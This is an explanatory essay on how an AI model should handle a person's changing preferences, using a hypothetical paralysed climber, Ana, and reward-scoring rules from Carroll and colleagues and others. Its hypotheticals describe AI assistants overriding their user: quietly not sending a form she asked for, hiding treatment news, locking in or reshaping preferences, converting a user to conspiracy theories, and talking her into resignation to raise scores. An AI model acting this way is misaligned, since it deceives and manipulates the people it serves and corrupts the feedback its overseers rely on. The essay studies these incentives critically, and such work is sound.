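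At three months, Ana was unhappy but not in agony, and she was probably able to decide. Her assistant could have shown her research on the treatment, put her in touch with people who had lived with paralysis for years, and asked her to wait a few weeks. If she had still wanted to go to the clinic, the assistant should have made the booking. At 39, she may be glad the clinic turned her away, but she could still be angry to learn that her assistant had quietly failed to send the form.

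## Preferences endorsed on reflection

Ana at three months and Ana at 39 might disagree less if both had the right facts and enough time to think. Her assistant could then follow the preferences she would endorse on reflection, and might not have to weigh one self against another. But philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what reflection means, including who does the reflecting, what that person knows and where she starts from.

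### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish not to act on it is a higher-order one. When the addict takes the drug, he follows his strongest craving but goes against his higher-order desire.

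In Frankfurt's account, Ana herself does the reflecting, with her present desires and whatever information she has. The account is useful for sorting out her desires on a given day. If at three months she can't face the plans for her house but wishes she could, the assistant has a reason to help her look at them. But at three months she also stands by her wish for the clinic, and at 39 she stands by her wish for the business. Both desires pass, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

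It's also unclear why higher-order desires should be decisive. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, thinks the account creates dilemmas for itself. A familiar one is that people can question their higher-order desires too. Ana might be glad that she no longer cares about summits, and then wonder whether she should be glad. Frankfurt later answered that the questioning can stop once someone is satisfied with her desires and has no wish to change them. That answer is awkward here because adaptation also produces satisfaction. Ana would pass Frankfurt's test whether she had thought carefully about summits or had just stopped noticing the loss. Bruckner's reflective test has the same weakness.

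### An adviser who knows everything

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of her body, psychology, circumstances and history, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. He calls this idealized person A+, then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position.

In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, so he would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Railton's test uses what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie rather than for himself, because their needs differ. Similarly, Ana-Plus would have no use for a phone call with one of the clinic's former patients, but she might well want Ana to make one.

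Ana-Plus would presumably know whether the treatment was going to work on Ana's spine, so she could decide at once. The assistant knows only that the treatment has about a 5% chance of working. Railton's account therefore defines what is good for Ana, but the assistant would still need a way to find out what that is. At best, it could ask what a calm and well-informed Ana would choose if she knew the odds.

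Railton also holds that what is good for a person can change over time. Something is good for her at a particular time if it serves an interest that rests on facts about her at that time, including her tastes and her ability to acquire new ones. Ana therefore has one adviser at 33 and another at 39. Railton mentions that changing interests raise further issues, but he doesn't pursue them.

The account works best for wants that depend on facts, as Lonnie's wish for milk does. Zhuang (2025) argues in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that, for things people want for their own sake, the account either struggles to explain why the adviser's view should have any authority over the person or becomes circular. If Ana loves being in the mountains for its own sake, it's hard to say what Ana-Plus could know that would make her a better judge of that love than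 Ana is.

### Extrapolating a person's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future AI far more capable than people should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and "were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

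In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI predicts where a person's thinking would lead, without the person actually reflecting. The prediction starts from the person's present state of mind, then adds what the AI knows about the world and changes in character that the person would welcome. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. If Ana is bitter at three months and wishes she weren't, the AI would try to predict what she would want without the bitterness.

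Yudkowsky describes three ways in which such a prediction can become unreliable, and each could happen with Ana:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. At three months, Ana could easily understand that she would be less keen on the clinic if she knew its real success rate. She might have found it absurd, or insulting, to hear that she would come to love drawing maps.
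- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. The assistant might have been fairly sure that she would find new work she loved, but not whether it would be map-drawing or teaching.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Ana would be muddled if she would regret going to the clinic after going, and regret refusing after refusing.

When the prediction is too uncertain, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also thinks an uncertain prediction should count for more as a warning than as a reason to act. For example, a fair chance that Ana would bitterly regret the treatment could justify warning her bluntly, even if an equally uncertain prediction that she would be glad of it couldn't justify booking it.

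Yudkowsky is much stricter about people who help other people. He thinks a friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He exempts the AI he has in mind from this rule, since it might have a complete readout of Fred's brain. Ana's assistant has only her messages, bookings and logs, so the rule for friends seems to fit it better.

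Kazeev and Phan (2026) object in *Position* that extrapolated volition still defines the right answer as whatever people would want, so a developer has to solve the whole problem of extrapolation first. They propose training AI systems to be competent within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Those limits would require the assistant to correct the clinic's 40% figure, but they wouldn't settle the choice between the clinic and the business, which Kazeev and Phan would probably class as a legitimate trade-off between values.

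### Whether the two starting points converge

Suppose Ana at 33 and Ana at 39 both learn everything known about the treatment and life with paralysis. Ana at 33 has the corrected values from the earlier example: 2 for the life she could build, 4 for walking again and 1 for a failed treatment. She would therefore accept the treatment if its chance of success was above 33%. Ana at 39 has built that life and values it at 3.5, with the other two values unchanged, so she would accept the treatment only if its chance of success was above (3.5 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 83%.

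At 5%, both selves refuse the treatment, so the assistant doesn't have to decide which of them to follow. At 90%, both would accept. In between they disagree, and more information about the treatment won't help because they already have all of it. Reflection can therefore settle a particular decision even if the two selves' values still differ. It wouldn't settle even this one if Ana at 33, knowing all the facts, valued walking enough to accept the treatment for a 5% chance, and her message to her friend doesn't rule that out.

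Even reflection from a single starting point might lead to more than one result. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky refers to humanity's "possible reflective equilibria", in the plural. People reach a reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit together. Railton likewise allows that several sets of wants could be equally good for one person. He suggests that we might work out what A+ would want by changing one belief at a time, but only if the order of the changes does not affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". If Ana meets a happy wheelchair user and then a patient who walked out of the clinic, she may end up with different preferences than if she had met them in the opposite order.

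### Comparing lives from the inside

In the mid-1990s two philosophers questioned whether a fully informed adviser is possible. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), starts from the idea that to compare lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it. She could perhaps live them one after another, but then the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. Ana's first summit, for example, was thrilling partly because she had never stood on one before. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that someone who had been through this could be trusted to compare the lives well.

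Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), adds that how people appreciate a life depends partly on their own character. Ana's appetite for risk at 33 was part of why she found climbing wonderful, and her patience at 39 is part of why she finds map-drawing absorbing. One adviser may not be able to have both traits at full strength. An adviser who did would be so unlike Ana that Ana could reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should matter to her.

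One reply is that an adviser can give good advice about a life without having lived it. Lonnie-Plus can recommend water without having experienced every possible holiday. Railton adds that questions about small changes of belief, such as what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him, often have fairly definite answers. Ana also has only a few lives to compare: running the business, walking again and living with a failed treatment.

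These replies seem good enough for an assistant that has to correct a few mistakes before Ana decides, but they are less convincing if it has to judge whether climbing or map-drawing is the better life for her overall. That comparison depends on what each life is like from the inside, which Sobel and Rosati think no single adviser could fully grasp.

### A rational self beneath the errors

Some economists try to find a person's true preferences by removing the effects of mistakes from her choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, they argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, stuck inside a psychological shell that causes errors. They see no good psychological evidence for such an inner agent.

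In their example, a customer chooses cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently and fruit otherwise. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he might still choose differently in the two cases, because seeing the cake may make him feel more like eating it. He hasn't reasoned badly, so removing errors doesn't produce a preference that stays the same however the food is arranged.

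Ana might lean towards the clinic after a weekend with her old climbing partners and towards the business after a good week at work. She may have made no mistake either time, and may have no settled preference. An assistant looking for her real preference would still have to treat at least one of these leanings as a distortion.

Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right when someone can point to the mistake. For example, the assistant can correct Ana's belief in the brochure's 40% figure without assuming such an agent. The reply helps less with her two moods, because nobody can say which of them is the mistake.

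### A limit on later regret

Kanwal and Tran turn endorsement into a constraint on what an AI system may do. Their formula judges a whole history, τ, which includes the state of the world, the person's beliefs and preferences, and the AI's actions, up to a fixed date T:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$$

Here θ_T is the person's preferences at date T, and D measures how dissatisfied she would then be with events up to that date. D is high if she would prefer that those events had differed in some readily available way. The system may follow a policy only if D stays within a tolerance, ε.

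Kanwal and Tran chose a single date for simplicity, but the choice matters a lot for Ana. Suppose the tolerance is 2, and let D be the number of points by which she would rate the other option higher, based on her ratings at each date.

| Date of judgement | Dissatisfaction if the assistant got her into the clinic | Dissatisfaction if it helped her retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0 | 8 |
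| Five years | 5 | 0 |

If T is three months, only the clinic is permissible, and if T is five years, only retraining is. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period, or give later regret less weight. Either would reduce the effect of one bad month, but the designer would still have to choose the period or the discount.

A more serious problem, which Paul and Sunstein raise about nudges, is that the history also shapes the person who judges it. If the assistant had got Ana into the clinic, she might have spent those five years on treatment and exercises and approved of that too, so both histories could pass the test.

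Kanwal and Tran add other constraints that deal with part of this problem. One limits the total difference between the person's expected preferences and those she would have had under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the AI, and how fast that difference can grow. Another requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average. An assistant that hid news about spinal research from Ana for five years could violate both.

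But Ana would have been paralysed under the baseline too, so the injury's effects on her preferences don't count as the assistant's influence. Her endorsement of her life still passes, even if she came to endorse it only because she gave up hoping for anything else. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the related limit that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's life already includes harm such as addiction or discrimination.

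They also leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, which parts of the history count as changeable, how to combine momentary wants with deeper values at date T, and how large the tolerance should be. They describe these choices as modelling decisions that involve moral commitments. Their paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiment, so we don't know how well any version would work with real people.

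### Reasons, values and roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not make preferences, even idealised ones, the target. They doubt that anyone knows how to put extrapolated volition into practice, and they point out that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They propose modelling a decision in three steps: the person evaluates each option by several values, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then decides.

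This could help explain why Ana's rating of life with a disability rose from 2 to 8. Suppose she cares about mastery (with a weight of 0.5), company (0.3) and independence (0.2).

| What she thinks life with the disability offers | Mastery | Company | Independence | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 33 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| At 39 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

In this version, her values and the weight she gave each one never changed. She learned that a life she had thought would be lonely and dull could give her much of what she cared about. The assistant could then follow her later judgement with more confidence, because it would be based on the same values and better information. This argument would not apply if she had stopped caring about mastery.

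Ana may not be able to give such weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people sometimes can't say which of two options is better, even though they don't consider them equal. She might feel this way about a small chance of walking and a large chance of worse pain. An assistant that forced her to assign numbers would then be inventing a preference she doesn't have.

For a general-purpose assistant, they propose using the standards of the role as the target. A good assistant, they suggest, doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants. It helps her make an informed choice when the choice is hard, without trying to optimise her life for her. It also lets her values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. Ana's assistant would explain the evidence on the clinic and the finances of the business, say that it couldn't tell her which was better, and carry out her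 decision.

This avoids naming one version of Ana as the true one, but it relies on her being there to decide, and somebody still has to define good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that society should define it collectively, and that developers can train systems on people's judgements of how an ideal assistant behaves. If those people see disability as outsiders usually do, they might prefer an assistant that keeps urging Ana to seek a cure.

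Much of the field has not separated values from preferences in this way. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, analysed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They chose papers from 2016 to 2024 and favoured highly cited ones, so newer work may do better.

### Ways of asking

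An assistant that can't consult an ideal adviser can still help the real Ana reflect, but each way of doing so risks changing the preference it is meant to reveal. Railton notes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people's answers depend on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options, and that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

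*Talking to people who have lived it* could correct mistakes that statistics don't. At three months, Ana could have spoken to someone five years into paralysis, and to someone whose treatment at the clinic had failed. Julie Gassaway and colleagues (2017) ran a randomised trial of peer mentoring for patients newly in rehabilitation with spinal cord injuries or diseases, and found that mentored patients' confidence in managing their condition grew faster. The trial didn't test whether their treatment preferences changed or whether they later stood by their choices. An assistant could also influence Ana a great deal by introducing her only to people who are content with life after paralysis.

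*Vivid information* has been tested more directly. In *Video Decision Support Tool for Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2009), Angelo Volandes and colleagues asked 200 older people what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Everyone heard a description of the condition, and about half also watched a two-minute film of a patient. Of those who saw the film, 86% chose care aimed only at comfort, compared with 64% of the others. Six weeks later, 6% of the film group had changed their minds, compared with 29% of the others.

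The film clearly made people's answers more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. It showed the patient from the outside, and outsiders often misjudge how a condition feels. A film of someone struggling into a wheelchair might make Ana's preferences just as stable and leave her with a worse idea of her future.

*Trial periods* let a person find out what an option is like. Ana could run the business two days a week for six months before committing her savings, but she can't try the treatment and then undo it. Trials therefore tend to favour options that can be tried. This tendency is stronger because, as Kanwal and Tran report, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when they were unsure to begin with. The assistant could allow for this by agreeing with Ana beforehand what would count as failure, such as losing more than 10,000 euros.

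*Delay* helps when a strong emotion is likely to pass. The researchers who surveyed people with locked-in syndrome recommended it for that reason. Delay is less useful against slow adaptation, which continues during the wait. The opportunity may also be lost, as it was at three months.

Repeated questions can show how firm an answer is. The assistant could tell Ana that the treatment works for 1 patient in 20 and, on another day, that it fails for 19 in 20. It could also ask what she would want if the true chance were 1% or 50%. Kazeev and Phan consider such questions a real improvement on simply asking people what they prefer, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers. If the assistant keeps asking after Ana has given the same answer several times, she may reasonably take it as pressure to change her mind.

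A reasonable plan for Ana at 39 is to check the latest results, speak to two former patients with different outcomes, and answer the question again a month later. If she still refuses the clinic, the assistant can treat her refusal as settled for now. These steps won't determine how much of her 200,000 euros she should keep in case a better treatment appears. That depends on how much she still wants to walk compared with everything else she wants, and two equally careful versions of Ana could choose different amounts.

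## What an AI system does under each rule

Two equally careful versions of Ana could choose differently, so whoever builds her assistant has to decide how it should score a plan that those versions disagree about. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring such plans and found that each can either lead an AI system to change people in ways they may not want or make it so cautious that it does very little.

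### A decision process with changing rewards

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probabilities of the states each action could lead to, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon.

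In a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process, Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ for the person's current state of mind. It covers anything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so a year of treatment can be worth 3 under one value and 1 under another. Actions can change θ as well as the world, with probabilities

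$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

where s is the state of the world, a is the system's action, and t counts the steps from zero.

θ is much broader than a preference. Carroll and colleagues find it odd to call a new belief a new reward function, but current methods of learning rewards mix beliefs and moods in with preferences. When Ana's estimate of the treatment's chances fell from 40% to 5%, such a method would have recorded a new θ, even if she valued walking as much as ever.

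To judge whether a system has changed someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume that the system can always do nothing. The *natural evolution* of θ is the course it would take if the system did nothing, and a policy influences the person if it makes θ take a different course. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best under it influences the person, even if only as a side effect.

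Suppose Ana's assistant is planning the five years after she leaves hospital. Each year it can put her money and effort into pursuing recovery, put them into building a life with the disability, or do nothing. Here are some invented scores for one year of each:

| Who is judging | Pursuing recovery | Building a life | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Ana | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| Adapted Ana | +1 | +8 | 0 |

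Ana starts out unadapted. If she spends a year building a life, she is adapted from the next year on, and nothing else changes her. The assistant knows all of this, which is far more than a real one would know. Unadapted Ana would want all five years spent on recovery, while adapted Ana would want them spent on building a life. No policy is best for both, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

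Their eight rules differ in who judges each year:

| Rule | Who judges each year | What the assistant does for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Ana as she was at the start | Recovery for five years |
| Final reward | Ana as she is at the end | Building a life for five years |
| Privileged reward | One self, picked by the designers | Depends on the self they pick |
| Real-time reward | Ana as she is that year | Building a life for five years |
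| Myopic reward | Ana as she is that year, planning one year at a time | Recovery for five years |
| Natural shifts reward | Ana as she would have been that year without the assistant | Recovery for five years |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ana as she is that year, with influence forbidden | Recovery for five years |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Recovery, with up to three years of building a life |

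### Letting one self judge every year

Under initial reward, the assistant maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t)$$

where θ₀ is Ana's state of mind at the start. Five years of recovery score 15, and five years of building a life score −10. The assistant therefore pursues recovery throughout, and Ana never finds out that she could have had years worth 8 to her.

This rule is meant to leave the system with no reason to influence anyone, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can fail in two ways. The first is *lock-in*, in which the system keeps someone from changing. In their example, a robot helps a player in a cooking game. She enjoys only serving finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. When she is near the onions and could easily add one to a pot, the robot blocks her, because a player who likes handling onions will serve fewer dishes.

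Ana's assistant could have a similar reason to keep her away from contented wheelchair users. If she has to agree to each year of treatment, meeting one might lead her to stop. Relearning her preferences every year wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept her in one state of mind, she may express the same preferences again.

The initial-reward rule can also drive people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant still pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because he rated that life highly at the start.

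Final reward replaces θ₀ with θ_H, the state of mind at the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

Under this rule, five years of building a life score 40. Ana would have rated the first year −2 while living through it, but it counts as 8 because her final self approves of it. The argument for this rule is that people judge best in hindsight. The objection is that it lets the assistant do anything to her earlier selves as long as her final self is pleased.

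Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now rates this at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. Under final reward, the system should convert him even if it has only one step to act. The best plan for Derek under this rule is for the assistant to push him to write until the last step and then stop, so that he dreams of being a poet again when he gives the verdict.

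For privileged reward, the designers pick one state of mind, θ\*, and use it for every year:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t)$$

Coherent extrapolated volition is a rule of this kind, although nobody could reach the state of mind it relies on. If the designers pick earlier Ana, the assistant pursues recovery and scores 15. If they pick adapted Ana, it builds a life for her and scores 40. How well the rule works depends on which Ana the designers pick, and the rule includes no guidance on how to choose.

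### Letting each self judge her own year

Real-time reward uses the state of mind the person is in at each step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

Building a life scores −2 in the first year and 8 in each of the next four, for a total of 30, while recovery scores 15. Adding the scores this way seems fair, since the Ana who lives through each year judges it. But, like Pettigrew's weighted average, the sum works only if the two selves share a scale. If her standards had shifted so that an 8 on her new scale was worth less than 4.25 on her old one, recovery would score higher.

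A system using real-time reward can even override a preference that a person holds in every state of mind. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in her first state of mind rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her second, she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states, but influence puts her in the second, where both ratings are higher, so the system influences her at every step except the last.

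The best option also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. If it plans only one year for Ana, recovery scores 3 and building a life scores −2. Over two years both score 6, and over three or more years building a life scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two states of mind, predictable effects and no way to reverse the change. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, there is some horizon long enough that causing the change is the best plan.

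Myopic reward avoids long plans by maximising only the next step:

$$R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

Each year, recovery is worth 3 to Ana and building a life is worth −2, so the assistant keeps choosing recovery and never gets her through the first bad year of building a life. A short horizon also leaves out the long-term harm of influencing people. Clickbait raises a reader's interest today and damages her trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon could also let a system learn to make people addicted.

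It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video service always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It makes one choice at a time, but its developers keep retraining its prediction model on what viewers did next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions become accurate enough, this process eventually produces the same policy as long-term planning.

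### Measuring against doing nothing

Natural shifts reward judges each year by the state of mind the person would have been in if the system had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. In the original example Ana never adapts unaided, so this rule gives the same answer as initial reward. If she would have adapted by herself after year two, the rule uses her original preferences for the first two years and her adapted preferences for the last three. The assistant then pursues recovery for two years and helps her build a life for the next three, which scores 6 + 24 = 30.

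If the assistant isn't sure whether Ana would have adapted, it averages the two judges' evaluations, weighted by the chance that she would have. Building a life is the better choice for any year when the chance that she would have adapted by then is above 5/12, or about 42%. To estimate that chance, the assistant has to predict how Ana would have lived without the assistant.

Under this rule, the assistant also has to ignore how Ana feels. If two years of treatment kept her hoping for a cure, she might still not have adapted in year three. She would then rate her first year of building a life at −2, but the assistant would count it as 8. The rule also doesn't protect Derek. He would naturally go on dreaming of poetry, so the assistant would still push him into it.

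Constrained real-time reward adds up the same yearly scores as real-time reward, but allows only policies that leave θ on its natural course:

$$P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\ldots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This protects Derek and Bob. For Ana it again means five years of recovery, because spending an early year building a life would change her. If she would have adapted unaided after year two, the assistant can pursue recovery for two years and then help her build a life, as under natural shifts. But if treatment would delay her adapting, the constraint forbids treatment too, and the assistant's best option is to do nothing for two years.

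Carroll and colleagues propose another rule, which they call ParetoUD. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

EU_θ is the expected total when one self judges all the years. Of the policies that pass, the rule keeps those that are Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues describe the first condition as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires people to approve of a nudge both before and after it.

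Doing nothing scores 0 for both Anas, so neither may end up below 0:

| Years of building a life (the rest on recovery) | Earlier Ana's total | Adapted Ana's total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 19 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 26 | Yes |
| 4 | −5 | 33 | No |
| 5 | −10 | 40 | No |

Each extra year of building a life lowers earlier Ana's total by 5 points and raises adapted Ana's by 7. The rule therefore can't choose between zero, one, two and three years. It also doesn't take into account the order of the years. With one year of building a life, Ana could spend the first four years on treatment that she wants and build a life in the last. Or she could build a life first, adapt, and then spend four years on treatment that she no longer cares much about. Both plans have the same totals in the table, but the real-time reward is 10 if she builds a life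 last and 2 if she does it first.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a method from social choice theory, the study of group decisions, might break such ties. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) uses one candidate to score an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends. The method treats each friend at each time as a separate individual and multiplies all their results together. Multiplying the two Anas' totals gives 75, 120, 95 and 0, so one year of building a life would win. Doubling all of adapted Ana's numbers would double every product without changing the winner, so the two selves don't need to share a scale. But the method weights the two selves equally, however long each is around, and four years of treatment followed by one year of retraining seems a poor plan for someone with decades ahead of her.

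Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always counts as unambiguously desirable, so ParetoUD would often recommend it. ParetoUD wouldn't recommend it for Ana's five years, because both selves prefer recovery to doing nothing. The objection is stronger for a single decision on which the selves are opposed. Suppose the assistant had only one year to plan, and adapted Ana rated recovery at −1. Adapted Ana would then prefer doing nothing to recovery, and earlier Ana would prefer doing nothing to building a life, so only doing nothing would qualify.

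### Allowing a limited amount of influence

In their extension of this framework, Kanwal and Tran treat influence as unavoidable and try to limit it. They track the person's beliefs separately from her preferences, so when she revises her estimate of the treatment's chances, the system no longer has to treat the change as a new reward function. The system maximises its best estimate of her well-being, subject to constraints such as the budget for total influence described earlier.

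Suppose the assistant maximises real-time reward and uses up one unit of its budget for each year that Ana is adapted when she otherwise wouldn't have been. With a budget of two, it can't start to build a life until year three. The five years are then worth 3 + 3 − 2 + 8 + 8 = 20, compared with 30 if it starts at once. The budget delays a good change as much as it protects Ana from a harmful one.

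The baseline matters even more than the size of the budget. Kanwal and Tran suggest that designers of a teaching system might compare its influence with a human tutor's instead of with doing nothing. For Ana, the equivalent might be a good rehabilitation counsellor. If the counsellor would have started her on a new career in year one, the assistant could do the same without using any of its budget.

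Kanwal and Tran also propose that a system keep more options open for a person the less sure it is of what she wants. Ana's assistant might set aside part of her money while her preferences are still changing.

### Why lower aspirations raise the score

Final and real-time reward both lead the assistant to build a life for Ana, which many people would think is right. But it does so only because adapted Ana gives high scores, and there may be easier ways to get them.

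Suppose the assistant could instead spend a year persuading Ana to expect very little from life. Earlier Ana and adapted Ana would both rate that year at −2, but resigned Ana, who exists after it, would rate every year at 9, whatever happens in it. Real-time reward and final reward would then both favor talking Ana out of wanting a career over helping her find one. Under real-time reward, a year of persuasion followed by four years of doing nothing scores −2 + (4 × 9) = 34, compared with 30 for building a life. Under final reward, it scores 5 × 9 = 45, compared with 40.

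ParetoUD rules this plan out because, although resigned Ana would accept any plan, her other two selves would rather have a year of recovery than a year of persuasion. Initial reward also rules it out, but it prevents good changes too. The protection comes from consulting a self whom the assistant hasn't made easier to please.

Klassen and colleagues point out that a system serving many people could have an incentive to make their preferences more alike, because less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy. An assistant that has to satisfy Ana at several ages would likewise have an easier job if she never changed her mind.

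*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns of AI delegates that pursue a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing her ability to change it. If Ana asks for a quiet life out of resignation, an assistant could turn down every invitation and let her qualifications lapse, which might leave her few ways to get something else if she later wanted it.

Carroll and colleagues argue that, under strong simplifying assumptions, common training methods resemble these rules. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks resemble real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at the time. Inverse reinforcement learning resembles initial reward. RLHF resembles final reward if each word of an answer counts as a step, because raters judge the answer after reading it. If each whole answer counts as one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward. The raters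 are usually strangers to the user. Training on their ratings rewards an assistant for winning them over, which may or may not lead it to influence Ana in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that flattery, the most obvious way to please people, doesn't raise satisfaction scores much. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers had some participants talk to a chatbot that they had made more sycophantic. Participants then rated how useful and enjoyable the conversation was and whether they would want the same chatbot for a future task. If anything, they slightly preferred the ordinary version. This may mean that companies have already tuned their chatbots to the amount of flattery people like. But the experiment tested flattery within a conversation, not a slow change in what people hope for, which they might not notice.

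### Whether the cause of the change matters

It seems to matter whether Ana changed because of an accident, the passing of time or her assistant. The rules that compare her with a baseline treat these causes differently, because they count only what the assistant adds as influence.

But whether a change is natural doesn't determine whether it is good. Left alone, Ana might have stopped seeing her friends and come to prefer it that way. If the assistant instead found her a map-drawing class that led to a new career, the baseline would count her loneliness as natural and her new career as influence. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes how an AI system can cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones, and a ban on influence addresses only the first problem.

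It also isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that has handled Ana's bookings for years. It could mean going silent or continuing to suggest climbing trips. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

They also argue that the mathematics alone can't settle which changes are legitimate. They give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates the nudge at −100, while energised Diana rates it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let a system convert Bob, yet any rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

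The same is true of Ana's scores. They could describe someone who discovered that she was good at drawing maps, or someone whose assistant hid all news of treatments until she gave up. One reply is that designers should add to the description whether the assistant deceived her. Carroll and colleagues accept that this would help in a simple case, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that deals with all of a person's life. They also prove that an ordinary decision process with a single fixed reward function can express any of these scoring rules if its states include the whole history. A system could therefore follow a rule that disregards preferences produced by deceit, but people would have to decide on that rule.

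Keswani and colleagues likewise conclude from their kidney study that the right technical remedy depends on why a person's views changed. If her views are still forming, for example, the system should give her more cases to think about before treating her answers as final.

Who caused a change matters most when developers evaluate the assistant. If they count approval that the assistant got by hiding things, training will favour doing so. An accident doesn't create this problem, because following Ana's preferences after her fall doesn't reward anybody for causing it.

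What the assistant should do next is a separate question from whether it succeeded. Suppose it hid news of treatments from Ana, who now loves her work and doesn't want to go to the clinic. Sending her there against her will would wrong her a second time. The assistant should tell her what it hid, let her reconsider, and then follow her answer. Its developers can have it act on what she wants without counting her contentment as a success.

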